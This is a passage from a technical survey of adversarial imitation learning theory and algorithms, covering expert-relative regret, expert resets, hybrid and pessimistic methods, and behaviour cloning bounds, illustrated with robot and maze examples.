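| Robot | Expert's score | OPT-AIL's score | MB-AIL's score | OPT-AIL's interactions | MB-AIL's interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

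The interaction columns show how many steps each method took to reach its best performance. On Hopper and Walker2d, where the final scores were close, MB-AIL needed about 29% and 38% as many steps as OPT-AIL. On Humanoid the step counts are hard to compare, because OPT-AIL levelled off at about a third of the expert's score.

These savings fit the theory on reusing data, since a learned model lets the policy practise on simulated steps, but they are weaker evidence for optimism. A separate test on a 9 × 9 grid doesn't settle the case for optimism either, because Li and colleagues' online learner explored by making occasional random moves.

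Results from the neural version of OAL suggest that standard locomotion tasks may not need much directed exploration. Shani and colleagues' proof depends on an exploration bonus, but they describe none for the neural version, which still outperformed GAIL on simulated robots with ten demonstrations. Unlike the robot on the tree, a walking robot can get useful feedback from small changes in its movement. The large mazes where Ren and colleagues' baseline scored zero would be a harder test of whether approximate optimism can guide a long search.

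## Why matching the expert is enough

The algorithms in the previous section make it easier to find the best policy under each reward, but the learner may not need that policy. Ren and colleagues point out that the reward player picks reward functions under which the expert scores higher than the learner has so far. The expert isn't necessarily the best possible policy under such a function, so a learner that looks for the optimum may be aiming for a higher score than the expert's.

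### Three standards for the policy player

Suppose the reward player picks f_1, ..., f_T over T rounds. The policy player's own total reward over those rounds has to match one of three totals, depending on the method:

| Standard | Total to match | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Σ [max over π of J(π, f_t)] | Dual methods |
| No regret | max over π of Σ J(π, f_t) | Primal methods |
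| Expert-relative | Σ J(π_E, f_t) | The theorem below |

The expert-relative total is never larger than the other two:

Σ J(π_E, f_t) ≤ max over π of Σ J(π, f_t) ≤ Σ [max over π of J(π, f_t)]

The left-hand inequality holds because the expert is one of the policies in Π. The right-hand one holds because a player that can change its policy every round can do at least as well as one that can't. A policy player that best-responds or has no regret therefore also matches the expert, but one that matches the expert may fail both other standards.

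For example, suppose a maze has a north wing and a south wing that both open at the start. The reward player alternates between a function that gives one point per step in the north wing and one that gives the same in the south wing. Both functions also give 0.4 points per step on the expert's route. Over 100 steps, the expert earns 40 points, the best response earns 100 in every round, and the best fixed policy, such as always going north, earns 50 on average. A learner can also earn 40 without entering either wing. It then falls short of the best response by 60 points per round and of the best fixed policy by an average of 10, but it meets the expert-relative standard exactly.

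Ren and colleagues turn this standard into a definition. A policy player has expert-relative regret of at most Reg_π(T) if, whatever rewards it faces,

Σ [J(π_E, f_t) − J(π_t, f_t)] ≤ Reg_π(T)

Only the total gap between the learner and the expert across all rounds matters, so a round in which the learner beats the expert makes up for one in which it falls behind. An earlier proof by Swamy and colleagues required the learner to be close to the expert in every round. If a learner is 50 points behind in one round out of 25 and level in the others, that proof gives a bound based on 50 points, although the average gap is 2 points.

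### The theorem, line by line

The reward player also has to do its job, which is to find rewards that expose the learner's shortcomings. Its regret compares the leads it found for the expert with the lead under the best fixed reward:

max over f in F of Σ [J(π_E, f) − J(π_t, f)] − Σ [J(π_E, f_t) − J(π_t, f_t)] ≤ H · Reg_f(T)

The factor H is there because Ren and colleagues measure this regret per step of an episode. (Their formulas sometimes treat f as a cost. Here it is always a reward.) Let π̄ be the mixture of π_1, ..., π_T. Their Theorem 3.3 states that

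J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ Reg_π(T)/T + H · Reg_f(T)/T

The proof takes four lines:

1. J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) = (1/T) Σ [J(π_E, r) − J(π_t, r)]. The mixture plays each policy equally often, so its expected reward is the average of theirs.
2. This is at most max over f in F of (1/T) Σ [J(π_E, f) − J(π_t, f)], because the true reward r is one of the functions in F.
3. That maximum is at most (1/T) Σ [J(π_E, f_t) − J(π_t, f_t)] + H · Reg_f(T)/T, by the definition of the reward player's regret. This line replaces a single worst-case reward with the rewards that the learner actually faced.
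4. The remaining sum is at most Reg_π(T), by the definition of expert-relative regret.

Swamy notes that this proof was harder to find than its simplicity suggests.

The maximum in line 2 is the game loss of the mixture, so the theorem bounds the gap under every reward in F at once. Shani and colleagues had already used T times this quantity as their measure of regret in 2021. They argued that the expert is the natural comparison because the optimal policy is undefined when the true cost is unknown. But they compared against the expert only for the final result. Inside the game, their policy player must still aim for the optimal policy against changing costs, a requirement that Ren and colleagues relax.

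For example, let H = 100, T = 10,000 and Reg_f(T) = √T = 100. The reward player's term is then 100 × 100 / 10,000, or 1 point. If the learner is on average 2 points behind the expert, Reg_π(T) is 20,000 and the policy player's term is 2 points. The mixture is therefore at most 3 points worse than the expert under the true reward. With a million rounds, the reward player's term falls to 0.1 points, but the policy player's term stays at 2 unless the learner's average gap to the expert shrinks.

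Both regret terms are necessary. In the four-leaf cycle described earlier, the learner beats the expert by one point in every round, but its mixture is a third of a point worse than the expert. The learner's expert-relative regret is −1 point per round and the reward player's regret is 4/3, which add up to the 1/3-point gap.

The order of play affects how hard the standard is to meet. In Ren and colleagues' definition, the policy player chooses π_t knowing only the rewards up to f_{t−1}. A dual learner sees f_t first, and a best response to f_t does at least as well as the expert under that reward. If the learner plays that response one round late, the reward may have changed, and the response may do worse than the expert. The proof uses only the totals, so it works for either order, provided the reward player keeps its own regret low under the same order.

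### A puzzle about dual methods

A learner can save interaction by searching close to the expert's route. Such a search competes only with policies that visit roughly the same states as the expert. This suits a primal method, because the expert's policy is an equilibrium strategy in the game. A dual method, however, needs a best response to the current reward, and the expert may be far from optimal under that reward. In the maze with two wings, a robot that stays near the expert's route might find a policy worth 42 points and never discover the one worth 100.

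Swamy and colleagues at first concluded that this ruled out dual methods. In one version of their 2023 paper, they gave the example of a small forked tree in which the dual method never picks the expert's policy. They also pointed out that the expert can do arbitrarily badly under a single distracting reward. A guarantee that requires every response to be nearly optimal would then be worthless. But they prove a performance guarantee for dual methods in the paper's appendix, and Swamy writes in the 2026 thesis that these methods also work, "but for a subtle reason".

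The earlier reasoning went wrong by relying on the best response, which the proof above never uses. In the round where the robot finds 42 points, it is 58 points short of the best response but 2 points ahead of the expert, so the round lowers its expert-relative regret. The robot also doesn't have to play the expert's policy in any particular round, because the guarantee is about the mixture. Swamy's thesis explains that doing as well as the expert in each round is enough if a no-regret algorithm picks the rewards.

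### What happens to the learned reward

The weaker standard gives up a guarantee that a dual learner has when it finds true best responses, namely that the expert is nearly optimal under f̄, the average of the rewards. No policy can earn more under f̄ than the best responses earned on average. Those responses can't have beaten the expert by more than H · Reg_f(T)/T on average, because F contains the negative of each of its members and so the game loss is never below zero. With the numbers above, no policy beats the expert under f̄ by more than one point.

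A learner that only keeps up with the expert gives no such assurance. If it matched the expert perfectly from the first round, its regret would be zero under any rewards. The reward player's gradient would also be zero, so the reward would stay at its arbitrary starting value f_1. The policy would be as good as the expert's, but the expert might do very badly under f_1.

This is harmless if the aim is to imitate, but it matters if the engineer wants to reuse the reward, for example to train a robot in a different building. Swamy and colleagues list this kind of transfer among the main benefits of inverse reinforcement learning, which they define as finding a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Even a reward with that property may not transfer, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

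### What the theorem assumes

The reward class F must contain the true reward or a close approximation, and the reward player must be able to keep its regret low. Ren and colleagues note that gradient descent does this because the expert's lead is linear in f. Their argument doesn't cover neural-network discriminators such as GAIL's, whose output isn't linear in their weights.

The figure of √T also leaves out a constant that depends on the size of F. If the reward player uses multiplicative weights to choose among mixtures of 1,000 functions, the standard bound on its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 743 instead of 100. The reward player's term in the theorem is then 7.4 points instead of one.

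Ren and colleagues assume that the policy class Π contains the expert. None of the four lines uses this assumption, but it ensures that at least one policy in Π has zero expert-relative regret. If no policy in Π does as well as the expert, the theorem still holds, but Reg_π(T)/T may never become small.

The proof also assumes that the expert's score under every reward is known, but in practice the learner must estimate it from N demonstrations. Let e be the largest error in this estimate over all f in F. The error can make the expert look worse under the true reward and better under the rewards the reward player picks, so it adds 2e to the bound. An error of one point would raise the bound in the example from 3 points to 5.

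The number of demonstrations needed depends on how much the expert's score varies between episodes. If the standard deviation is 10 points, 400 demonstrations give a standard error of half a point for one reward function. But the estimate has to be accurate for all the functions in F at once, so a richer class needs more demonstrations. A designer who enlarges F to make sure it contains the true reward therefore needs both more demonstrations and more rounds.

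As in the bound for OAL, more rounds can't make up for too few demonstrations. In *IL-SOAR* (2025), the total shortfall over K rounds with N demonstrations is at most on the order of √K + K/√N, or 1/√K + 1/√N per round. Ignoring constants, 100 demonstrations make the second per-round term 0.1. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million lowers the first from 0.01 to 0.001, so the sum only falls from 0.11 to 0.101. The bound in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a similar term that depends on the number of demonstrations. Moulin and colleagues likewise need a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² for an error of ε.

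### Keeping up with an expert known only from recordings

The expert's own policy has zero regret under the expert-relative standard, whatever the rewards and however long the game lasts. But the learner has only recordings of the expert, not the policy itself. The theorem does not show how to turn those recordings into a policy that performs as well as the expert's, or how much interaction this takes.

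If the policy player clones the recordings and plays the resulting policy in every round, its term stays near 20 points for any number of rounds. The cloned robot from the first section scores about 20 points less than the expert under the reward that makes the gap between them largest, and a competent reward player will find that reward.

Relaxing the standard does not always make the search easier for a learner that ignores the demonstrations. On the tree with 1,048,576 leaves, only the expert's leaf has a positive true reward, so the expert is optimal and the three standards coincide. The learner therefore needs as much interaction as before unless it also uses the demonstrations during its search.

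The relaxed standard helps when other policies can beat the expert, or when the learner can't rule out that they might. In the earlier example with partial credit, the expert's route earned 18 points and an unexplored path might have earned up to 20. A learner that needs a best response has to check that path, but one that only needs to match the expert can stop at 18. It can calculate this target before taking a step by adding up the current reward along the recorded episodes.

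Not all recent theory has adopted the weaker standard. The 2026 proof in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* still measures the policy player's error against the optimal policy for each reward, with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. This helps mathematically because small changes to a policy barely lower its score near an optimum, so the bound on the policy player's shortfall depends on the square of the error in the estimated action values. Cutting that error tenfold cuts the bound a hundredfold. The bound also covers the shortfall against the expert, who can't score higher than the optimum in this penalised game. But the proof relies on optimistic value estimates, which make the learner explore places the expert never visits.

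## Resets, expert data and pessimism as substitutes for wide search

A learner that only has to match the expert can search near the states the expert visits, which the demonstrations show. It can start its episodes in those states, add the expert's steps to its training data, or treat any action missing from the data as bad.

### Searching backwards from the expert's states

In the tree with 20 junctions, suppose the current reward function gives a reward only at the expert's leaf. The robot has a recording of the junctions the expert passed, but not the buttons it pressed, and a simulator that can place the robot at any of those junctions. Starting an episode from one of them is called an expert reset. The robot begins at the last junction and tries both buttons. It then moves back one junction at a time, trying each button there and then pressing the buttons it has already learned for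 the later junctions. Working back to the root this way takes 40 episodes and 420 steps, whereas a search from the root takes about half a million episodes on average.

Swamy and colleagues built this idea into moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP), which learns a separate policy for each step of the episode, last step first. For step h it works as follows:

1. *Reset.* The learner starts from a random state that the expert visited at step h.
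2. *Random action.* It takes one action at random.
3. *Follow-through.* It follows the policies it has already chosen for the later steps until the episode ends.
4. *Choice of policy.* After many such episodes, it picks the policy for step h with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards in F. The loss is the expert's action compared with the learner's, with the learner's own later policies taking over after either one.

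The last part only requires choosing between actions at states the learner can already reach. Let ε be the loss divided by H. To reach a given ε with probability 1 − δ, each of the H stages needs at most on the order of

log(|Π||F|/δ) × H³|A|²/ε²

interactions. This is polynomial in the horizon, where the standard templates can need |A|^H, although the analysis assumes an unlimited supply of expert states.

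The polynomial bound is large. The final policy's gap to the expert is at most ε̄H², where ε̄ is the average error over the H stages, so guaranteeing a gap of at most half a point over 20 steps requires an ε̄ of 0.00125. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is then about 4 × 10^11 interactions, while trying every leaf of the tree takes 21 million. The bound is lower than the number for exhaustive search only when the tree has about 42 steps or more. The 420 steps above are a better guide to what resets can do on an easy problem.

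### The price of practising everywhere

The main drawback is the factor of H² in the gap. The cloned robot described earlier loses an average of 9.9 points per episode by taking the one-way door at the first junction. Its error at that step is 9.9/100, or 0.099. The average error over the 100 steps of the route, ε̄, is only 0.00099, but multiplying it by H² gives the full loss of 9.9 points. A learner that starts equally often from every part of the route spends only a hundredth of its practice on the first junction, although everything else depends on it. Swamy and colleagues prove that this method cannot avoid the H² factor in the worst case.

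Cloning has the same worst case and needs no interaction, but a simulator can still help, as an environment with three parallel rows shows. The expert stays in the middle row, and each step in the top two rows earns a point. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step moves down by mistake in one episode out of ten, and its later policies all go straight. If the first step is cloned, it also goes straight, and the learner loses about 10 points on average over 100 steps. A learner that has practised the later steps in the simulator can anticipate the mistake and move up first, so the slip only takes it back to the middle row, where it still earns points.

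This works when the learner is maximising that reward. It is less clear that this works in the worst-case game in step 4, because Swamy and colleagues also assume that F contains the negative of every reward. Under the negative of that reward, moving up looks about 10 points worse than the expert's move, so the safest choice is to go straight, as the cloned policy does.

Learning a separate policy for each step is also cumbersome when episodes last 1,000 steps. No-regret moment matching (NRMM) learns a single policy instead. In each round, the learner picks a random step, starts from an expert state recorded at that step, takes a random action and follows its previous policy to the end of the episode. It then trains on the results of all rounds so far. NRMM has the same interaction bound per round and the same H² factor as MMDP, but the number of rounds depends on how quickly the average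 regret falls.

Both methods also have dual versions, which run the whole policy search again for each new reward. Swamy notes in the thesis that this multiplies the work. With 100 steps and 1,000 rewards, primal MMDP goes through 100 stages in total and dual MMDP through 100,000.

### FILTER's mix of starting points

FILTER, the practical algorithm in the same 2023 paper, starts each episode from an expert state with probability α and from the ordinary start otherwise. With α = 1 it is NRMM, and with α = 0 it is close to a standard primal method. Its gap to the expert is at most the smaller of ε̄H² and ε_RL × H, where ε_RL is the learner's error per step when it starts from the beginning. If H is 100, ε̄ is 0.001 and ε_RL is 0.05, these limits are 10 and 5 points, so the gap is at most 5 points. Swamy and colleagues hoped that resets would quickly produce a passable policy and that ordinary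 starts would then refine it. They could not prove that a mixture does this, because good performance on a blend of two sets of starting states doesn't guarantee good performance on either.

FILTER was tested on three simulated locomotion tasks and two large mazes for a four-legged robot, with ten runs each. The locomotion learners had 25 demonstrations. Cloning would have matched the expert under those conditions, so the environment sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one to make the tasks harder. FILTER found strong policies significantly faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. An even mix (α = 0.5) worked best for locomotion, perhaps because a robot has to learn to accelerate before it can copy the expert's gait. In the mazes, α = 1 worked best.

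FILTER's strongest maze results were obtained by also training the policy on expert data, which the original paper did not mention. Ren and colleagues, two of whom had led the FILTER work, disclosed this in a footnote a year later. When they ran FILTER as a baseline on the large mazes, it scored zero. The original maze scores are therefore not evidence that resets alone are enough.

### Training on the expert's steps

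Resets are easy in most simulators but often impossible on hardware. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, which nobody can place in mid-air halfway through. Ren and colleagues therefore leave the starting point alone and change the training data. Their first algorithm, Hybrid Policy Emulation (HyPE), is a dual method:

1. *Reward step.* The reward player takes one gradient step that raises the expert's lead over the current policy.
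2. *Collection.* The learner runs its policy from the ordinary start, and the algorithm adds these episodes and an equal number of expert episodes to a common store.
3. *Value update.* The algorithm fits the action values to the mixed data under the current reward.
4. *Policy update.* The policy shifts towards actions with higher values. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times before the reward changes again.

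From the first update, the expert's episodes give the learner on the tree a complete route to reward. The learner uses its own episodes to correct its estimates for the states its mistakes lead to.

The guarantee follows from the expert-relative theorem. With M value and policy updates per round, the gap is at most on the order of

H²/√M + H · Reg_f(T)/T

Ren and colleagues point out that the first term is linear in H when M is on the order of H². That can still be large. For 100 steps and ignoring constants, 10,000 updates leave a possible gap of 100 points, which is everything the expert earns in the maze. Reducing the possible gap to one point takes 100 million updates. The proof also needs Bellman completeness, the strong assumption about value functions described earlier, and an environment with low bilinear rank, a measure of how hard the environment is to learn. Without such conditions,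 there is no proof that the expert data reduces the interaction needed.

Their second algorithm, HyPER, does its resets inside a learned model that predicts the next state. In each round, it updates the reward as HyPE does, runs the policy in the real environment, and uses those steps and the expert's to improve the model. It then improves the policy inside the model, starting simulated episodes from expert states. The real robot therefore never has to be reset to a state such as the middle of a backflip.

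HyPER's gap is at most

(ε̄_π + 2√ε̄_M) H² + H · Reg_f(T)/T

where ε̄_π and ε̄_M are the average regrets of the policy and the model. The square root makes model errors expensive. Over 100 steps, ε̄_M would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^−9 before its term dropped to one point. A bound this loose explains which errors matter, but it can't predict how the method will do in practice.

### Locomotion and the large mazes

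In Ren and colleagues' main tests, each learner had 64 demonstrations of simulated robots walking or running, again with occasional random actions. HyPE and the other methods without a model ran for a million steps, and HyPER ran for 150,000. HyPE and HyPER reached the highest rewards, and their lead grew on the harder robots. They also beat FILTER, although they never reset the real environment. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because FILTER uses only the states in the demonstrations, while HyPE and HyPER also use the actions.

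The large mazes separate the ingredients more clearly:

| Method | Expert data in policy training | Expert resets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved GAIL | No | No | Zero |
| FILTER, run as a baseline | No | In the real environment | Zero |
| HyPE | Yes | No | Above zero, below cloning |
| HyPE with resets | Yes | In the real environment | Above cloning |
| HyPER | Yes | Inside the learned model | Above cloning |

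HyPER reached the level of cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. This suggests that the learner's early progress came from the expert's actions, and that resets added to it. But cloning, which used no interaction, did better than every interactive method that lacked either the expert's actions or resets. HyPER's resets also followed a schedule modelled on backward search, starting near the end of the expert's episodes and moving towards the start during training, so the order of practice may have contributed as well.

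### Low values for untried actions

Expert data gives the learner evidence that the expert's route is good, but not that other routes are worse. After one demonstration on the tree, the robot can work out that the correct button at the first junction is worth one point. The data contains nothing about the other button, so a neural network will extrapolate its value, and if the estimate is above one, the robot will try that button. It may find nothing, correct the estimate, and then move on to another untried button for the same reason. Wu and colleagues conclude that expert data in the replay buffer (the store of past steps) doesn't necessarily prevent needless exploration. To prevent it, the learner's estimate of everything that follows an untried action has to be low, not only the reward.

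Their remedy comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its estimates by trying actions, so its algorithms tend to assign low values to actions outside the data. One formal version considers value functions that fit the recorded steps reasonably well, and evaluates the policy using the one that rates it lowest relative to the behaviour in the data. On the tree, the data contain no presses of the wrong button, so its value falls to the lowest possible level, whereas an optimistic learner would set it to the highest. The robot then follows the expert's route without trying any other leaf.

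With pessimism alone, the learner would share the weakness of behavioral cloning, because it would have no data on its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues' framework, HyIRL, therefore keeps running the policy, adds the new steps to the data and trains the reward player on them.

They first tested expert data by itself, with 16 demonstrations on four simulated robots. With the expert's steps in the buffer, the average run reached 90% of expert performance in 140, 299, 207 and 165 iterations of 5,000 environment steps each. Without them, it took 331 iterations on the second robot and more than 200, 438 and 284 on the others. Four pessimistic algorithms then took the place of the ordinary learner, this time with about 64 demonstrations. The table gives the iterations each needed to reach 90% of expert performance and stay there for five in a row:

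| Policy learner | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SAC), expert data in buffer | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The pessimistic learners were faster than the ordinary learner in 14 of the 16 comparisons, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. IQL and LB-SAC were slower on HalfCheetah. AWAC's small lead on Hopper is well within the noise, as each average covers only three or four runs.

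These figures probably overstate how much search was avoided. Ren and colleagues report that plain cloning matches the expert on this kind of task with 64 demonstrations, which is why they added random actions. Wu and colleagues' table comes from tests without random actions, so a pessimistic learner that reaches 90% in six iterations may just be copying well. When Wu and colleagues added random actions on HalfCheetah, the version with CQL peaked at 107% of expert performance and the ordinary learner at 100%, compared with 78% for cloning.

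The evidence for pessimism is stronger in a small maze, where the ordinary learner reached 21% of expert performance with expert data in its buffer, compared with 74% for cloning and 97% for HyIRL with CQL. This is consistent with the argument that expert data doesn't always remove the need to search, but one maze and one pessimistic algorithm aren't enough to establish how general the result is.

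### When the learner cannot follow the expert

Staying close to the expert is a poor strategy for a robot that can't do what the expert does. For example, a humanoid robot's joints don't bend like a person's, and a human driver may understand a hand gesture that a car's sensors miss. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of pessimism, and Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study the same problem for resets in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*.

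Expert resets can fail in two ways. The learner may be unable to reach the state it practises from. For example, a humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never manage to get there. Or the learner may reach the state but be unable to continue as the expert would, like a robot arm that brings a peg to the edge of a hole but lacks the sense of touch to insert it.

No algorithm can handle every such case efficiently. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 lower bound by Jia and colleagues, which shows that for any number C up to 2^H, there are problems with C candidate policies where finding a nearly optimal one takes on the order of C queries to the expert or to a simulator. This holds even if the expert can state the value of any action on request. The obstacle is not a shortage of demonstrations, since a tournament that compares every pair of policies needs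 only a modest number of them. But the tournament also requires knowing the environment's dynamics, and no one could run it on neural networks.

Their way round the lower bound is a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. It asks how much of the possible improvement the learner's class can capture at the states the expert visits. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of action a, meaning how much more reward it leads to than carrying on with the current policy π. The completeness error is

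ε_Π = max over π in Π, f in F of { E[max over a of A(s, a)] − max over π′ in Π of E[A(s, π′(s))] }

with both averages taken over the expert's states. The first term allows the best action in every state, and the second allows only what a policy in Π can do. A class can have a small error without containing the expert, as long as it has some other way to do nearly as well.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, combines backward search with a no-regret reward player. With unlimited expert data and T rounds, its gap is at most

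Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|F|/T)

where ε is the accuracy of the backward search. More practice reduces the second term and more rounds reduce the third, but nothing reduces the first except a more capable robot. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that local search avoids quadratic compounding if ε_Π stays constant as the horizon grows.

A constant can still mean a large loss, however. Suppose a robot's sensors can't identify the right door at the first junction of the 100-step maze, so it always takes the one-way door. It loses 99 points at one of the expert's 100 states, which makes ε_Π about 0.99 and the first term 99 points. This meets the condition because ε_Π stays bounded as H grows. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't cover problems where no policy can recover from a mistake.

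### Other places to start from

If the learner can't reach the expert's states, the theory suggests starting from states that the best policy in Π would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so GUITAR can add starting states from other data, such as imperfect demonstrations by the same robot. Their usefulness depends on how well they cover the states the best policy visits. If that policy spends 10% of its time in a corridor that makes up 2% of the data, the coverage factor is at least 5, and a larger factor weakens the guarantee.

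Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tried several sets of starting states:

- *A blocked maze.* A barrier closed the expert's corridor, so the learner had to go round the other way. With resets to states along the open route, GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve it.
- *A time limit.* Episodes ended after 50 steps, before the learner could reach the second half of the maze. Starting only from the first half was faster than starting from all the expert's states.
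- *A different body.* The learner's limbs and joint ranges differed from the expert's, so the simulator could not reproduce the expert's poses at all. States from a policy with the learner's own body sped up training compared with ordinary starts.
- *Part of the expert's data.* In the large mazes, with no added misspecification, expert episodes shorter than 500 steps worked as well as the full set, while the longer ones failed. The short episodes were concentrated nearer the goals.
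- *A cloned policy as a substitute for resets.* A cloned policy drove the robot for a random number of steps before the learner took over. This helped where the cloned policy was good, but not on the humanoid, where it was poor.

The first three tests gave GUITAR an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because the researchers took its starting states from the best policy the learner could play, which they had already trained. These tests show that good starting states help, but finding such states is most of the problem.

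Expert resets worked in the test with short and long episodes, which also seems to conflict with FILTER's result of zero in Ren and colleagues' large mazes. One possible reason is that every adversarial method in this test began with 10,000 steps of cloning, so the learner had already used the expert's actions.

### Searching around a cloned plan

SAILOR, a more recent method, searches locally while the robot is acting. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) introduces it for robot arms with cameras. A cloned policy proposes the next eight actions. A planner generates 256 random corrections to this plan, runs each through a learned model of the environment, and scores the outcomes with a learned reward. It then samples again around the better corrections. The robot carries out the first corrected action and plans again.

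The search is local because it only considers changes to what the cloned policy would do. Like HyPER, SAILOR trains its model on expert and learner data together. It also adopts a mild form of the pessimism in earlier methods by including a penalty for uncertainty in its estimate of reward beyond the eight steps. From time to time, it retrains the cloned policy on the planner's corrections so that the robot won't need to repeat the same search.

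On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR consistently succeeded more often than a cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations. The cloned policy still did worse when given five to ten times as many demonstrations, and its success rate levelled off after about 100 demonstrations. But SAILOR also practised in the environment, unlike the cloned policy, so which method is more practical depends on how hard it is to obtain demonstrations and practice runs. Jain and colleagues also compared SAILOR with an adversarial method that updates the cloned policy directly, without a model of the environment. That method did worse than SAILOR even with five times as much interaction. The two methods differ in both the model and the planning, so the result supports the combination rather than local search alone.

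A planner that tests many options against a learned reward might also find actions that score well without accomplishing anything. Jain and colleagues tested for this by raising the number of corrections from the usual 256 to 2,048, and success rates didn't fall.

### What each option requires

| Method | Needs in practice | Main assumption or weak point |
|---|---|---|
| MMDP, NRMM | A simulator that can start from expert states | Errors can grow as H² |
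| FILTER | The same | No proof that the mix of starts improves on either |
| HyPE | The expert's actions | Bellman completeness and low bilinear rank |
| HyPER | The expert's actions and a learned model | The model must be accurate near the expert's and learner's routes |
| HyIRL | The expert's actions | The learner must be able to follow the expert |
| GUITAR | Resets to states the learner can reach | Small completeness error and good coverage |
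| SAILOR | A cloned policy and a learned model | Good actions must lie close to the cloned plan |

Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER if the simulator allows resets, partly because it can learn from demonstrations that don't record the expert's actions, such as video. They prefer HyPER where an accurate model is feasible, especially for a robot that does several jobs in the same kitchen, since one model can work for all of them. HyPE is the fallback when neither resets nor an accurate model is available. It requires the least in practice, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment that an engineer can rarely check.

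## Starting from a cloned policy, including in language models

A learner can clone the expert first and begin adversarial training from the clone, instead of searching near the expert's route. Suppose that on the tree with 20 junctions, the cloned robot presses the correct button with probability 0.95 at every junction. It reaches the expert's leaf in 36% of its episodes, while a robot that presses at random gets there about once in a million. The clone's policy gradient at each junction is about 0.018, compared with 0.0000005 for the random robot. Since the clone already reaches the expert's reward, one could object that no global search remains.

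The objection holds only while adversarial training preserves the behavior the robot has copied. If training lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.7 at every junction, the robot reaches the leaf about once in 1,250 episodes. A cloned start therefore helps only if the clone is good and adversarial training doesn't ruin it.

### When cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains the policy to give the expert's recorded actions the highest possible probability. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, that Π contains it, and that an episode's total reward is at most R. With N demonstrations and probability 1 − δ, the clone's gap to the expert is at most on the order of

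R × log(|Π|/δ) / N

The horizon matters only if R or the policy class grows with it, because the argument counts episodes instead of steps. The clone and the expert behave identically until the clone first picks a different action, and from then on the clone can lose at most R. The logarithmic loss adds up over a whole episode, so a small loss limits the share of episodes in which the clone departs from the expert. With a million policies, δ = 0.01, R = 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is about 1.8 points, ignoring constants.

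If the expert acts partly at random, the bound gains a term that shrinks more slowly:

√(σ² × log(|Π|/δ) / N)

σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices change its expected total reward. If the expert tosses a coin to choose between two equally good corridors, σ² is zero and the faster rate still holds. If one corridor is worth 100 points and the other 80, σ² is 100, and the extra term is about 1.4 points in the same example.

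Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these rates in general, even one that can question the expert during training. To see why, suppose one episode in 1,000 starts in a room with two buttons, and pressing the wrong one forfeits the whole episode. There is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 demonstrations starts there. If none does, a learner that doesn't know the true reward can't find out which button the expert would press, however long it practises in that room.

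Interaction can still help in narrower cases, such as when the class has a separate policy for each step, because log|Π| then grows with the horizon H. In an environment with a finite number of states S, cloning needs on the order of H²S/ε demonstrations for an error of ε. MB-TAIL, the algorithm that maps the environment first, needs on the order of H^1.5 S/ε, about a tenth as many for 100 steps. Interaction can also help in misspecified problems, which the bound excludes. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, the bound is of little use because a clone almost never matches a deterministic expert exactly.

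### Why a cloned policy gets worse

In practice, a cloned start has helped adversarial methods less than the tree suggests. Xu and colleagues, who introduced the method CoPT-AIL in 2026, cite four studies from 2018 to 2024 that found little benefit. The policy typically got worse early in adversarial training and lost most of the advantage it had gained from cloning.

They explain this with a bound for a primal method. The policy player starts from the clone π_1 and in each round shifts towards actions that earn more under the current reward, with a step size of η. The reward player starts from a random reward f_1 and best-responds from the second round on. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. After T rounds, the gap between the expert and the mixture of policies is at most the sum of four terms:

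| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reward error | (1/T) × {[J(π_E, r) − J(π_1, r)] − [J(π_E, f_1) − J(π_1, f_1)]} |
| Policy error | KL / (ηT) |
| Error from the policy's step size | ηH³/2 |
| Error from having few demonstrations | on the order of √(\|S\|\|A\|H²/N) |

KL is defined as before, with the clone as the reference policy. It is about 1.0 for the cloned robot on the tree and 13.9 for a robot that presses at random, so cloning greatly reduces the policy error.

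The reward error is the part of the clone's true shortfall that the first reward does not capture. The robot that enters the one-way door in one episode out of ten falls about 10 points behind the expert. If the random f_1 happens to give half a point more per step in the closed wing than on the expert's route, the clone scores about 5 points above the expert under f_1. The reward error is then 15/T, or 1.5 points after ten rounds. Xu and colleagues conclude that this error is the main bottleneck, because cloning the policy does not improve f_1.

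The bound only limits how bad the mixture can be, so it doesn't imply that the clone must get worse. The reward error also depends on the clone. A perfect copy scores the same as the expert under every reward, so its reward error is zero however bad f_1 is. With the step size that Xu and colleagues choose, the policy and step-size errors together are on the order of √(|S||A|H⁴/(TN)). The reward error is at most 2H/T, so it can exceed this sum only when there are very many demonstrations. With 100 squares, four moves, 20 steps and ten rounds, that takes about 400,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

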